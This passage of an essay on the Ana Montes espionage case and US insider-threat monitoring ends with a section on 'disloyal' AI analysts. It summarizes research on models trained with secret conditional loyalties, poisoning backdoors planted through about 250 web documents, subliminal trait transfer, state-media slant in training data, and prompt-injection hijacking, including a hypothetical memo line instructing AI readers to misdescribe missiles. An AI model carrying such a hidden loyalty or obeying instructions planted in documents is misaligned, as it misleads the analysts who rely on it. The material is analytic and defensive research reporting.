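Whichever account is right, investigators identified Montes by matching facts about an unknown spy's movements, access and communications with records about her. They did not need to judge whether she seemed loyal or whether her papers favored Cuba.

The method works because each clue rules out most innocent people. Imagine that the agent could have been any of 100,000 cleared staff. One innocent person in 500 visited Guantanamo at the right time, one in 50 used the DIA's message system, and one in 20 bought the right sort of computer that year. If these facts are independent of one another, the odds that someone who fits all three is the agent are about

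$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 500\times 50\times 20=5$$

That is 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. After the first two clues alone, it would be about 20%. The figures are invented, and the real clues were not independent, because people who study Cuba at the DIA are more likely than others to visit Guantanamo. Still, the clue about Guantanamo multiplies the odds by 500 in this example, while failing the screening polygraph described earlier multiplies them by five.

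Investigators also already knew there was a spy, so they only had to find the person who fit the evidence, not decide whether anyone was guilty.

Some of the matching facts had been in government files for years. The DIA had Montes's travel vouchers, and she had stated on a 1991 security form that she had paid her debt to Johns Hopkins, which may be the loan mentioned in the Cuban messages. None of this was suspicious in itself. It became useful only when someone could compare it with the messages, and agencies did not create programs to combine such records until after 2011.

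Montes could do little to protect herself from this, because she controlled what she searched for and carried but left the security of meeting places and transmissions to her handlers. If Popkin's account is correct, the Cubans exposed her by putting details of her life into messages the NSA could read. On the day of her arrest, agents found a line from Shakespeare's *Henry V* in her cubicle, about a king who knows his enemies' plans "by interception which they dream not of." She later said it applied to her double life.

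### From suspicion to arrest

A matching profile might justify an investigation, but prosecutors needed proof that Montes was passing secrets. The FBI sought authority from the court that considers, in secret, requests to monitor suspected foreign agents under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Congress extended this system to physical searches only after the arrest of the spy Aldrich Ames in 1994 (Taylor and Snow, *Cold War Spies*, 1997). The Ames case therefore gave the FBI a search power that it could use against Montes.

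The official review's account of the surveillance and searches is mostly redacted, but the affidavit for Montes's arrest fills some of the gap. It quotes messages from her laptop that provided evidence of what she was telling the Cubans, which the profile could not provide.

Meanwhile the DIA had to keep Montes from learning more secrets without alerting her. The most urgent problem was her research fellowship at the National Intelligence Council, due to begin on 2 January 2001. A separate inquiry by the DIA's inspector general, on a subject that censors have redacted, complicated the appointment that month. On 13 February the DIA's director froze all employees' outside assignments, saying the agency had lent out too many people. The freeze blocked Montes's fellowship without singling her out. In March, officials told her they would reschedule the polygraph the fellowship required.

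Montes still had a great deal of access. In August a Pentagon counterintelligence office proposed quietly reducing it, setting a deadline for the FBI, and preparing grounds to dismiss her if the FBI could not build a criminal case. The Inspector General later examined more than 3,000 emails and found that at least 85 people outside the FBI had known about the investigation. Many needed to know, but each additional person increased the risk of a leak. Montes also had four relatives at the FBI, all of them loyal, according to SpyCast.

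After the attacks of 11 September, the DIA's director said he would wait no longer for Montes's arrest. She had just joined a team that was to assess the results of American bombing in Afghanistan, and its members were preparing for several days of training. FBI leaders wanted more time because they hoped she would lead them to other members of the Cuban network. They arrested her on 21 September, which protected the war plans but meant giving up that chance.

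Montes told the Inspector General's staff in 2004 that nobody at the DIA had warned her. She had noticed people following her in the week before her arrest, but she stayed because she could not abandon the people she was helping. If she had fled, the FBI might have lost her despite a year of work.

### Whether they caught her by luck

One counterintelligence official told the Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky." Many others said much the same.

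Luck clearly affected the timing. If Valdez had gone through the usual channels, or had met a DIA investigator who had never heard of Montes, the search might have lasted much longer. Investigators were also lucky that Montes did not try to flee. But they could take advantage of their luck because the United States was deliberately collecting Cuban communications and the DIA was deliberately keeping its employees' travel vouchers.

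The remark is most accurate as a criticism of the system. The government already held the clues and the matching records, but in separate agencies, and it relied on one frustrated analyst to bring them together. Officials from the FBI and the DIA agreed that they had never seen better cooperation on an espionage case after that, though the agencies could presumably have cooperated just as well two years earlier.

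The same official also said that "we only really catch the dumb spies," and some evidence supports this too. Since 1976, at least 16 of the Americans Taylor and Snow studied had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets, and the FBI had met and arrested them. Another would-be spy threw classified papers over the embassy wall, but the Soviets thought the package was a bomb and called the fire department. Montes made no comparable mistake, so investigators needed information from the Cuban side.

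### How other spies came under suspicion

Ames betrayed the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union, and Major and Oleson count at least ten who were executed. Those losses prompted a slow search. According to Taylor and Snow, the FBI began looking for a spy inside the CIA by 1987, dropped the effort in 1989, resumed it in 1991 and identified Ames only in March 1993. He had meanwhile paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of about $62,000, so investigators could follow his money.

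The FBI made the same initial mistake in Hanssen's case as in Montes's. It focused on a suspect at the CIA and gave too little thought to other possibilities, including its own staff. It identified Hanssen after a Russian source sold it material from Moscow's file on him, including a recording of his voice.

Less is public about how the FBI came to suspect two other Cuban agents. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, had spied for about thirty years, and Manuel Rocha had been the American ambassador to Bolivia. Both had retired by the time undercover FBI agents posing as representatives of Cuban intelligence approached them, Myers in 2009 and Rocha in 2022, and both men talked. The FBI must already have suspected them before approaching them, but the original lead does not appear in the charges against them.

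Ronald Montaperto, a China specialist at the DIA, had permission to meet Chinese military officers as part of his job. Investigators looked into those contacts, and he eventually admitted giving the officers secret information. In 2006 he pleaded guilty to illegally keeping classified documents.

Myers and Montaperto, like Montes, were analysts. As far as is publicly known, no reviewer exposed any of the three by finding a slant in their papers.

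### Counting how spies are found

Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they are famous partly because the spies went uncaught for so long. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon research office, keeps the best public dataset. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used it to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses in that period. Among the 67 who started in 1990 or later, the authorities stopped about a quarter before they could pass anything on. Herbig's tables cover the offenders' backgrounds, jobs, methods, motives and punishments, but do not sort the cases by how investigators discovered them.

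According to *Treason 101*, an undated government security-awareness sheet, about half of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage were caught through a defector or a source inside the foreign intelligence service they worked for. The other main routes it lists are routine counterintelligence monitoring, tips from friends or spouses, and the spies' own mistakes. The list does not include reviews of the spies' written work, but this is only weak evidence against such reviews, since many of these people were sailors, clerks and engineers who wrote no assessments.

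The estimate of one half deserves some caution, because the sheet was written to deter employees from spying and includes no underlying data. But it is plausible. Major and Oleson count 125 people whom American authorities arrested or charged as clandestine agents between 1975 and 1992, and attribute the number partly to the twenty Soviet intelligence officers the FBI and the CIA had recruited. William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold the manual for a spy satellite to a Soviet officer who was working for the CIA.

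The sheet also states that 47% of cleared Americans arrested over a twenty-year period were caught within a year of starting to spy. Taylor and Snow found a similar improvement over time in their study of 139 Americans charged with spying. Excluding defectors, 23% of the spies detected from 1945 to 1977 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38% of those detected from 1978 on. Taylor and Snow give much of the credit to the surveillance law. But the authorities also began prosecuting more vigorously in those years, and an increase in clumsy volunteers would raise the percentage even if investigators had not improved.

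A more basic problem with all these figures is that nobody can count the spies who were never caught. Wood and Wiskoff (1992) acknowledged this in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, the first study from the Pentagon dataset. If there are as many undetected spies as detected ones, sources in foreign services have exposed about a quarter of all spies, not half. The problem distorts the figures on speed even more. They include a spy caught in her first week but omit one who retires undiscovered after thirty years, so the average career looks shorter than it is.

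The objection is sound, but known cases can still show that a method can catch a careful spy, even if they can't show how often it fails. Sometimes a foreign service's records also come to light and provide an independent list to compare with the arrests. Major and Oleson report that researchers using Soviet files and decrypted Soviet messages have identified 541 clandestine Soviet agents who were in the United States between 1940 and 1950. From 1945 to 1965, the authorities charged 43 people as Soviet spies. Even if all 43 were among the 541, the authorities charged only about 8% of the identified agents.

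Applying that 8% to the present would be a mistake. The United States had little counterintelligence when many of those agents began, and in 1945 the British traitor Kim Philby warned Moscow in time for it to suspend its American networks. Prosecutors also had trouble using secret evidence in court, so some known spies were never charged. But for at least one decade, the arrest statistics included only a small and unrepresentative minority of spies.

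Asked on Criminal's *Ana* (2024) whether there are a lot of spies in the country today, Carmichael answered, "Far more than people can probably even imagine." He knows better than most how long a skilled spy can go undetected, but like everyone else, he has no way of counting those still undetected.

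## Insider-threat programs and the monitoring of cleared staff

The search for Montes took years partly because separate agencies held the records that identified her. American agencies that handle classified information must now run an insider-threat program, which combines computer, personnel and security records to spot harmful acts by authorized staff. The government introduced this requirement in response to a leaker rather than a spy.

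### The order and the standards

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from classified networks and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published them. The authorities found out because Manning confided in a hacker, who reported the leak.

President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) on 7 October 2011. It directed agencies with classified networks to set up programs for detecting and preventing insider threats, and to report on their own compliance every year. It also created what became the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it a year to write binding standards for the whole executive branch. The White House issued the standards, along with a national policy, on 21 November 2012, about six weeks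 after the deadline.

The policy, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, defines an insider threat as the danger that someone with authorized access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly," to harm the security of the United States. This definition covers spies, leakers, and employees who break the rules through carelessness, so a program built to find all three will probably spend much of its time on careless employees.

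The 26 minimum standards for insider-threat programs require such things as a responsible senior official, trained staff, monitoring software and written procedures. The National Insider Threat Task Force has assessed progress toward them at more than 97 departments and agencies, according to its *Insider Threat Guide* (2024). An agency could meet all 26 without ever having caught anyone, and the task force calls compliance "just the first step."

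The task force's future is a little uncertain. Government Executive (2025) reported that officials expected severe budget cuts at the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which includes the task force. But the task force has scheduled training for 2026, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) Mission*.

### How a program works

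When an analyst logs in to a classified network, a banner warns her that the government may monitor what she does. She has already signed an agreement acknowledging this. Ordinary audit software records when she signs on, which files she opens, what she prints and whether she copies anything to a removable drive.

A second kind of software, called user activity monitoring, collects much more. On classified networks it must be able to record a user's keystrokes, take screenshots, copy the full content of emails and chats, and track files. Some agencies can watch a user's screen almost live.

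Nobody could read all of this, so the program's staff write triggers, which are rules that produce an alert when something unusual happens. Some triggers are simple, such as one for any use of a removable drive. Others compare an employee with her normal behavior. Suppose our analyst opens 80 reports on an average day, with a standard deviation of 15, and the staff want an alert when she goes three standard deviations above her average. The threshold is then

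$$80+3\times 15=125$$

If her daily totals follow a normal curve, she will pass 125 by chance about once in 740 working days, or roughly once in three years. An agency with 10,000 such employees would get 13 or 14 false alerts every working day from this one trigger. The figures are invented, and real work is less regular than a normal curve. Half the office might pass the threshold in the week of a crisis.

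Insider-threat programs combine computer logs with other records. Program staff can consult security files, polygraph reports, foreign travel and contact reports, financial disclosures, payroll records, disciplinary files and performance reviews. They may also obtain border-crossing data and credit reports from outside the agency. The additional records often clear someone. They may show, for example, that an analyst who suddenly started reading about Colombia had a new assignment.

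Colleagues are another source of information. Cleared employees must take insider-threat training within 30 days of starting and every year after that, and each agency must give them a secure, though not necessarily anonymous, way to report concerns online. The National Insider Threat Task Force notes that after espionage arrests, coworkers have admitted noticing something suspicious and not reporting it. Some had not recognized its significance or had not thought it important enough to report. Others did not know how to report it or did not want to be a "snitch."

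All of this goes to a central team, usually called a hub, which checks whether an alert is real and looks for an innocent explanation. If team members remain concerned, they open a preliminary inquiry. They can pass minor problems to the personnel office or an employee assistance program. If they find signs that someone may have disclosed classified information to a foreign power, the law requires the agency to tell the FBI immediately. The DIA skipped this formal referral in Montes's case.

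No detection rate or false-alarm rate for these programs is public. A true detection rate would be very hard to calculate because an agency would have to know about the spies it had missed. But agencies could measure something close to it by having a few trusted employees behave like spies and counting how many the hub noticed. They could also publish the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless, which they could calculate without knowing about undetected spies.

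### What a program would have recorded about Montes

Montes would not have set off most of the computer triggers. She relied on her memory, and the Department of Defense Inspector General reports that she searched only for subjects she could justify. The log would have shown no suspicious printing or copying, and her browsing would have looked like normal work for a Cuba analyst.

Comparing Montes with her normal behavior would also have failed, because she was already spying when she joined the DIA and her normal behavior there was always that of a spy. Her baseline could also have shifted for legitimate reasons. In 2001 she was in line to take on Colombia as well, and once she did, her reading about Colombia would have looked routine.

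Screen captures might have shown a faint pattern, since someone who memorizes reports may linger over them or reopen them, perhaps more often in the days before she meets her handler. But probably no one would have noticed this without knowing the dates of the meetings, and an investigator who knew those would already have had a suspect. Monitoring might also have missed some of her work. The task force acknowledges that agencies have difficulty installing monitoring software on some networks used for special access programs, and Montes had access to several such programs.

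The useful signals would have come from people and paperwork. By late 1996 a hub at the DIA could have had all of the following in front of it:

- the misstated degree from 1986, and the referral that officials let lapse;
- the adjudicator's doubts about her honesty in 1991;
- her request in 1992 for her own security file;
- the coworker's report of April 1996;
- her attendance at outside meetings on Cuba.

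The meetings are the weakest warning sign. From about 1990 to 1998, Montes attended an invitation-only study group in Washington where academics, officials and others discussed Cuba off the record. One of her supervisors defended this to the Inspector General, saying that "being exposed to multiple ways of thinking makes a person a better analyst." He was right, and an agency that treated such meetings as suspicious would end up with worse analysts. Montes's request for her own file looks more interesting in hindsight, but she was exercising a legal right.

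At least one other matter went unresolved in the 1990s. Officials ending Montes's access to a secret program asked her to come in and sign the forms, but she never came. On its own, this suggests only that she was busy.

I doubt these items would have exposed her in 1996. A hub would probably have opened an inquiry and interviewed the same people the DIA's special agent interviewed that year, with the same result. It might have watched her computer more closely afterward, but there was little on it to find. As with continuous vetting, her foreign travel would have meant little to anyone who did not already suspect her.

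An insider-threat hub could have helped much more from 1998, when the FBI was looking for a spy who had traveled to Guantanamo Bay. Staff with access to travel vouchers and computer accounts could probably have identified Montes as quickly as the DIA's investigators did in 2000, but only if the FBI had shared its clues. The standards entitle programs to intelligence about foreign threats only "as otherwise permitted," so a cautious FBI squad could keep the details of a spy hunt to itself.

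### Deterrence without detection

Monitoring affected Montes, although it did not expose her. The DIA warned employees that it might be watching their computers, and she assumed that it always was. The Inspector General concluded that the warning, along with her security training, may have deterred her from downloading files. If so, it limited the damage, because Havana received only what she could remember about subjects she was entitled to read, rather than whole databases like those WikiLeaks received.

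The evidence for this benefit comes largely from Montes, who had other reasons to rely on memory, including the random bag searches. Working from memory also let her feel like the Cubans' equal rather than what the Inspector General calls "a menial espionage tool." She might have avoided downloads even on an unmonitored computer.

It is also unclear how closely the DIA was watching. The Inspector General describes Montes's belief that the agency could trace her searches, then begins the next paragraph with "in actual fact," but censors have removed most of what follows. The phrase suggests that she may have overestimated the monitoring. If she did, the warning deterred her even though the DIA was doing little surveillance.

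Deterrence also made Montes harder to detect, because she avoided the acts that would have left a record. An agency that advertises its monitoring will probably lose fewer documents, but the remaining spies will be those who have learned to keep evidence out of its logs. The reduction in losses usually outweighs the added difficulty of detection.

### Three recent cases

Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance. From 2022 he shared classified information with friends on Discord, a chat service, first by typing it and later by posting photographs of documents. The government traced him only after the documents had spread across the internet in April 2023. A member of the chat group described him to the FBI, Discord supplied his billing records, and agents arrested him on 13 April.

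Monitoring helped build the case against Teixeira. Logs showed, for example, that he had searched classified reports for the word "leak" a week before his arrest. But the best early warning came from his superiors, who had seen him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and had told him in October to stop looking into matters outside his job. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some members of his unit had deliberately withheld information from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison that November. A court-martial added a dishonorable discharge in March 2025.

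Asif Rahman, who had been a CIA analyst since 2016, had a job closer to Montes's. On 17 October 2024 he printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, took them home, photographed them and sent the images to people not authorized to have them. The images were on social media the next day. The FBI arrested him on 12 November in Cambodia, where he was working. Prosecutors have said little publicly about what first led them to him, but records of who had opened and printed the documents would have been an obvious place to start. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 and was sentenced in June to 37 months in prison.

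Rahman had taken other documents earlier in 2024, so if anyone received an alert about his printing then, it did not stop him. After the October leak, investigators had a specific document and date to work from. They had no such advantage with Montes because the Cubans did not publish what she told them.

Starting in 2019, Nathan Laatsch worked as a computer specialist in the DIA's Insider Threat Division. In March 2025 he sent an email criticizing the Trump administration and offering classified information to a "friendly foreign government," according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, identifies the country as Germany. The FBI opened its operation after a tip about the offer, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia's *U.S. government employee arrested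 for attempting to provide classified information*. The tip presumably came from someone who had seen the email.

An undercover agent then posed as a foreign official. According to SC Media's *DIA IT specialist charged in espionage attempt*, Laatsch was interested in citizenship abroad, and prosecutors accused him of transcribing secret material at his desk and delivering it on a thumb drive. The FBI arrested him on 29 May 2025 after he left material at an agreed location. He pleaded guilty to one count on 26 August 2026, with sentencing to follow.

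Laatsch worked in the office responsible for catching people like him, but as far as is publicly known, he was caught because of an email he sent. He may have copied the material by hand because he knew what the monitoring software recorded. Such software does not record handwritten notes, and it would not have recorded what Montes memorized. The task force advises agencies to let only a few people know how their triggers work, and some programs have supervisors or outsiders review what the monitoring staff do. These precautions are sensible, but some people must still know the triggers and could use that knowledge to avoid them.

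These cases show that a program can miss people much less careful than Montes. They do not prove that the programs fail, because failures are much more likely than successes to reach a courtroom or the news. When a hub notices a problem early, the agency may simply remove the person's access or dismiss him, and the public may never hear about it.

### Disagreement and disloyalty

Critics worry that employees who know they are being watched will stop criticizing policy or reporting misconduct, and that officials will mistake political disagreement for disloyalty. Senators Ron Wyden and Chuck Grassley raised the danger to whistleblowers with the Director of National Intelligence in 2014. Software that records every keystroke can capture a complaint to an inspector general as an employee writes it. The National Insider Threat Task Force also lists equal opportunity complaints and mental health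 records among the personnel records it considers useful.

In reply, officials point to Executive Order 13587, which bars the programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Lawyers and privacy officials must help design each program, and the task force says agencies must not use one for political purposes or to retaliate against whistleblowers. It also says that programs look for unusual behavior and "do not target individuals."

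That last reply is weak, because the same guide defines user activity monitoring as the ability to record "the actions and activities of an individual, at any time." The legal protections are more substantial, but they mainly cover whistleblowing. An employee who tells colleagues at lunch that the Cuba embargo is cruel is not making a protected disclosure, so she has to rely on the good sense of whoever hears about it. No public measure exists of how often programs have wrongly investigated people for their opinions.

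Montes's case offers some support to each side. The Justice Department colleague who thought her disloyal for opposing American policy in Nicaragua was right about her, but by the same reasoning, most of her classmates would have been disloyal too. Laatsch was also angry at his government, but he differed from many other angry federal employees in that he offered secrets to a foreign state.

Looking for dissent would also have worked badly against Montes once she was established at the DIA and had learned to guard her opinions. In the 1990s, a program that monitored staff for criticism of US policy might well have flagged her more outspoken colleagues first.

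## What disloyalty would mean in an AI analyst

Some of the work that Montes did now goes to language models, AI systems that read and write text. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), he expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Government Executive reported that Ellis said they would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. By 2024 the CIA's OSIRIS platform was using a language model to summarize large amounts of openly available information, according to the Aspen Institute (2024).

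An AI analyst is an AI model or agent (a model that can also take actions) that searches, summarizes or judges intelligence reports for human users. It could do damage in some of the same places as a human analyst. If it summarizes 300 reports on Cuba in one page, the reader never sees what it left out. If an agency also uses it to check drafts against the standards, it takes over part of the reviewer's job.

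### A definition that does not need motives

An AI analyst is disloyal if its output consistently favors a party other than the one it is supposed to serve, and the people relying on it do not know about this tendency and would not notice it in ordinary use. The definition should not depend on whether a language model has motives in the sense that Montes did, because nobody can say with confidence whether it does.

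Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, offer a more exact version for loyalties that appear only under some condition $c$. Let $A$ be the favored party, $M$ the suspect model, and $B$ the same model before anyone added the loyalty. Then

$$P_M(\text{favors }A\mid c)>P_B(\text{favors }A\mid c)$$

while the two probabilities are nearly equal whenever $c$ is absent. This can be measured without asking what the model wants. But it requires model $B$, which researchers have in an experiment and an agency buying a finished model usually does not. The agency would have to work out what a loyal model would have written, and the same comparison is missing from the argument over Montes's papers.

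Lamerton and Roger also require that someone installed the loyalty before the model went into use. The broader definition covers loyalty of any origin, because a slanted summary misleads its reader whether or not anyone planned the slant.

Most bad answers from an AI analyst will be ordinary errors. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative. An invented source could do more harm than a small slant toward one party, but ordinary errors do not consistently favor the same party.

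Some errors are consistent, which makes them harder to tell from disloyalty. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crisis scenarios in *Hawkish AI?*. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek made significantly more hawkish choices than models such as GPT-4o, but its choices resembled those of Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama as well as another Chinese model. A model that recommends escalation whichever country it advises has a dangerous bias, but it is not serving Beijing. Testers can look for the difference by swapping the countries while keeping the evidence the same.

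A model that flatters its users might tell a hawkish reader that Cuba is dangerous and a dovish reader that it is harmless. This would make it useless as an analyst, but Havana would gain nothing on balance. A model loyal to Havana would tell both readers that Cuba is harmless. To distinguish flattery from disloyalty, testers should vary the user and keep the countries the same.

A restriction the developer has announced is not disloyalty either, since the customer can see it and buy something else. This is the least clear of these distinctions, because a developer can announce a rule and apply it in ways customers would not expect.

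### A loyalty installed by the developer or an insider

The most direct way to get a disloyal model is to train it to be disloyal. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson and colleagues identified AI systems' secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions as a key risk factor. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse, and AI systems secretly loyal to the plotter could replace some of them. Davidson and colleagues were writing about the future and had no disloyal model to examine.

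Lamerton and Roger then built small disloyal models from three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The versions had 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models were meant to be loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, they were meant to encourage the user to act, even by violence or sabotage. The training set had 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, the user held such views and the model encouraged them to act. In others, the user didn't hold such views, or held views that favored a different politician, and the model refused.

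All three models gave the disloyal answer in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition for it. They gave it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the condition and at most 1% of those about other politicians. On ordinary requests they behaved almost exactly like the original models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without refusals misbehaved much more often, in 22% of conversations that lacked the condition and 19% of those about other politicians, mainly ones politically similar to the favored one. Someone who tries to make a model loyal to one politician, but leaves out the refusals, may therefore make it loyal to that politician's whole faction.

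This experiment shows that someone can train a model to favor a particular party under some conditions and not others. It is less relevant to AI analysts than it may look, because urging a user to commit sabotage is crude. A spy service would prefer a model that called a Cuban deployment "unlikely" when the evidence pointed to a "roughly even chance." Lamerton and Roger did not test anything that subtle, and their largest model is small by current standards.

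As far as is publicly known, nobody has found a loyalty of this kind in a deployed model. The nearest case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it toward a specific political topic. The incident makes it more plausible that someone inside a company could redirect a model already in use, though steering a chatbot toward a topic is different from making it serve a particular party.

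### A loyalty planted through training data

An outsider does not need access to the company. Developers train their models on text from the public web, so an attacker can publish text and wait for them to collect it. Researchers call this data poisoning. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. (A trigger in this sense is an input or situation that switches on behavior a model otherwise does not show, unlike the alert rules in an insider-threat program.)

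Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text an attacker would need to poison a model. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that models process. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

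With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on about 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000016$$

or 0.00016%. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1%, a figure from one such study, the same model would have required about 155,000 poisoned documents. Almost any government could arrange to publish 250.

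Souly and colleagues also found with other behaviors that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. They trained one model to switch from English to German at the trigger, and others to comply with harmful requests that the models would normally refuse. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, so a planted behavior may not survive later training.

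Nobody has shown that the figure of 250 web pages holds for loyalties, such as making a model favor Havana. Making a model write gibberish is simple, and a foreign service would gain little from it except disruption. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a plain backdoor with a fixed trigger worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the versions of their loyalty that they diluted with ordinary text each involved about 48,000 exposures to poisoned examples.

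Poisoned data can also look harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through text unrelated to the trait. It works when both start from the same base model. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a stranger version. The researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

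Adding clean data ought to dilute poison, and here it did the opposite. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a simplified version gives the idea. Training has to attribute the trait partly to the task of writing number lists, with weight $a$, and partly to the name Michael, with weight $b$. Suppose the task is a strong feature with value 3 and the name a weak one with value 1. The poisoned lists then require

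$$3a+b=1$$

Training tends to keep weights small, and the smallest pair that satisfies this is $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$. The name contributes only 0.1, so when Michael asks for a short story he gets one in English. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the trait, which requires $3a=0$. Now $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, and the name alone is enough to produce German. (The feature values are invented.)

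The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the researchers used 600 examples with obsolete American bird names as the poison. When they added clean examples with modern names, the share of answers to Michael in the style of a nineteenth-century person rose from about 8% to 72%. Someone who tested only the suspicious examples would have thought they were nearly harmless.

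All of this evidence comes from small models, and most of the traits were chosen because they are easy to measure. An attacker would also need the developer to use thousands of matching clean examples, which is plausible for common tasks but outside the attacker's control. There is no public case of a deployed model with a loyalty deliberately planted by either an insider or an outsider.

### A tilt that nobody intended

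Governments were publishing slanted text long before language models existed. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long word sequences that also appeared in articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of that portion. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the match rate reached nearly 24% for some keywords. Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

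The researchers also tested whether such text changes a model by giving Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that any text in Chinese makes a model's answers more favorable to China.

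As expected, commercial models tended to favor China more in Chinese. Waight and colleagues report that nine human judges, comparing answers to the same questions without knowing which language each came from, rated the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models favored a government more in its own country's language where the press was less free. The cross-country result is only a correlation, and developers do not publish their training data, but the experiment with Llama makes the causal explanation fairly convincing. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search to state media in 114 languages.

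So, unlike the planted loyalties, an unintended slant toward a state is present in deployed systems. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, though they worry that governments will now pursue it on purpose. "Slant" is a better word for this than "disloyalty", because anyone who asks the same question in two languages can see it in ordinary answers. But an American analyst who uses the model only to summarize Chinese documents might never make that comparison, so the slant would be effectively hidden from her and could mislead her as much as a deliberate one.

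Training can also unintentionally create behavior that appears only under certain conditions. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of gaming tests, paired with a prompt that explicitly asks for this, hoping that the model will do it only when given that prompt. Clarke and colleagues mixed such examples with normal ones. The share of harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the prompt was present, and did not change under a normal prompt. Those answers did not serve any particular party. Some argue that training could accidentally produce a concealed loyalty to a particular party, but this has not been demonstrated so far.

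### Instructions hidden in the documents

The last origin leaves the model unchanged. An AI analyst takes both instructions and intelligence reports as text, and it can confuse the two. Suppose a Cuban officer knows that American agencies collect a certain ministry's memos. He adds a line to one memo instructing any AI system that reads it to describe the ministry's new missiles as training equipment. If the model follows that instruction, its summary will be wrong even though the memo is authentic and was copied accurately. Security researchers call this prompt injection or agent hijacking, and intelligence work is unusually exposed to it because adversaries wrote so much of the material being read.

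Experimenters have hijacked AI agents many times. In 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, tested agents in a simulated workplace. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole login credentials. Newer models do better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, hijacked this Chinese model. An automated system did hijack it by refining attacks step by step, though this took more attempts than with other open models. No intelligence agency has said publicly that one of its own AI analysts has been hijacked.

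A hijacked model is not disloyal by the definition above, because it has no lasting disposition toward Cuba and would follow instructions in a Danish memo just as readily. It is like an honest clerk who follows a forged order. The agency should worry about it at least as much as about a disloyal model, but switching to a model from a more trusted developer may not help, because the problem is that the model doesn't reliably separate instructions from evidence.

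### A model that repeats Chinese state positions

The same CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The announcement does not give the underlying rates, so the difference could be 1% versus 4% or 20% versus 80%. It also quotes the Commerce Secretary celebrating American dominance, so the department was not a neutral judge. In a later test in late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

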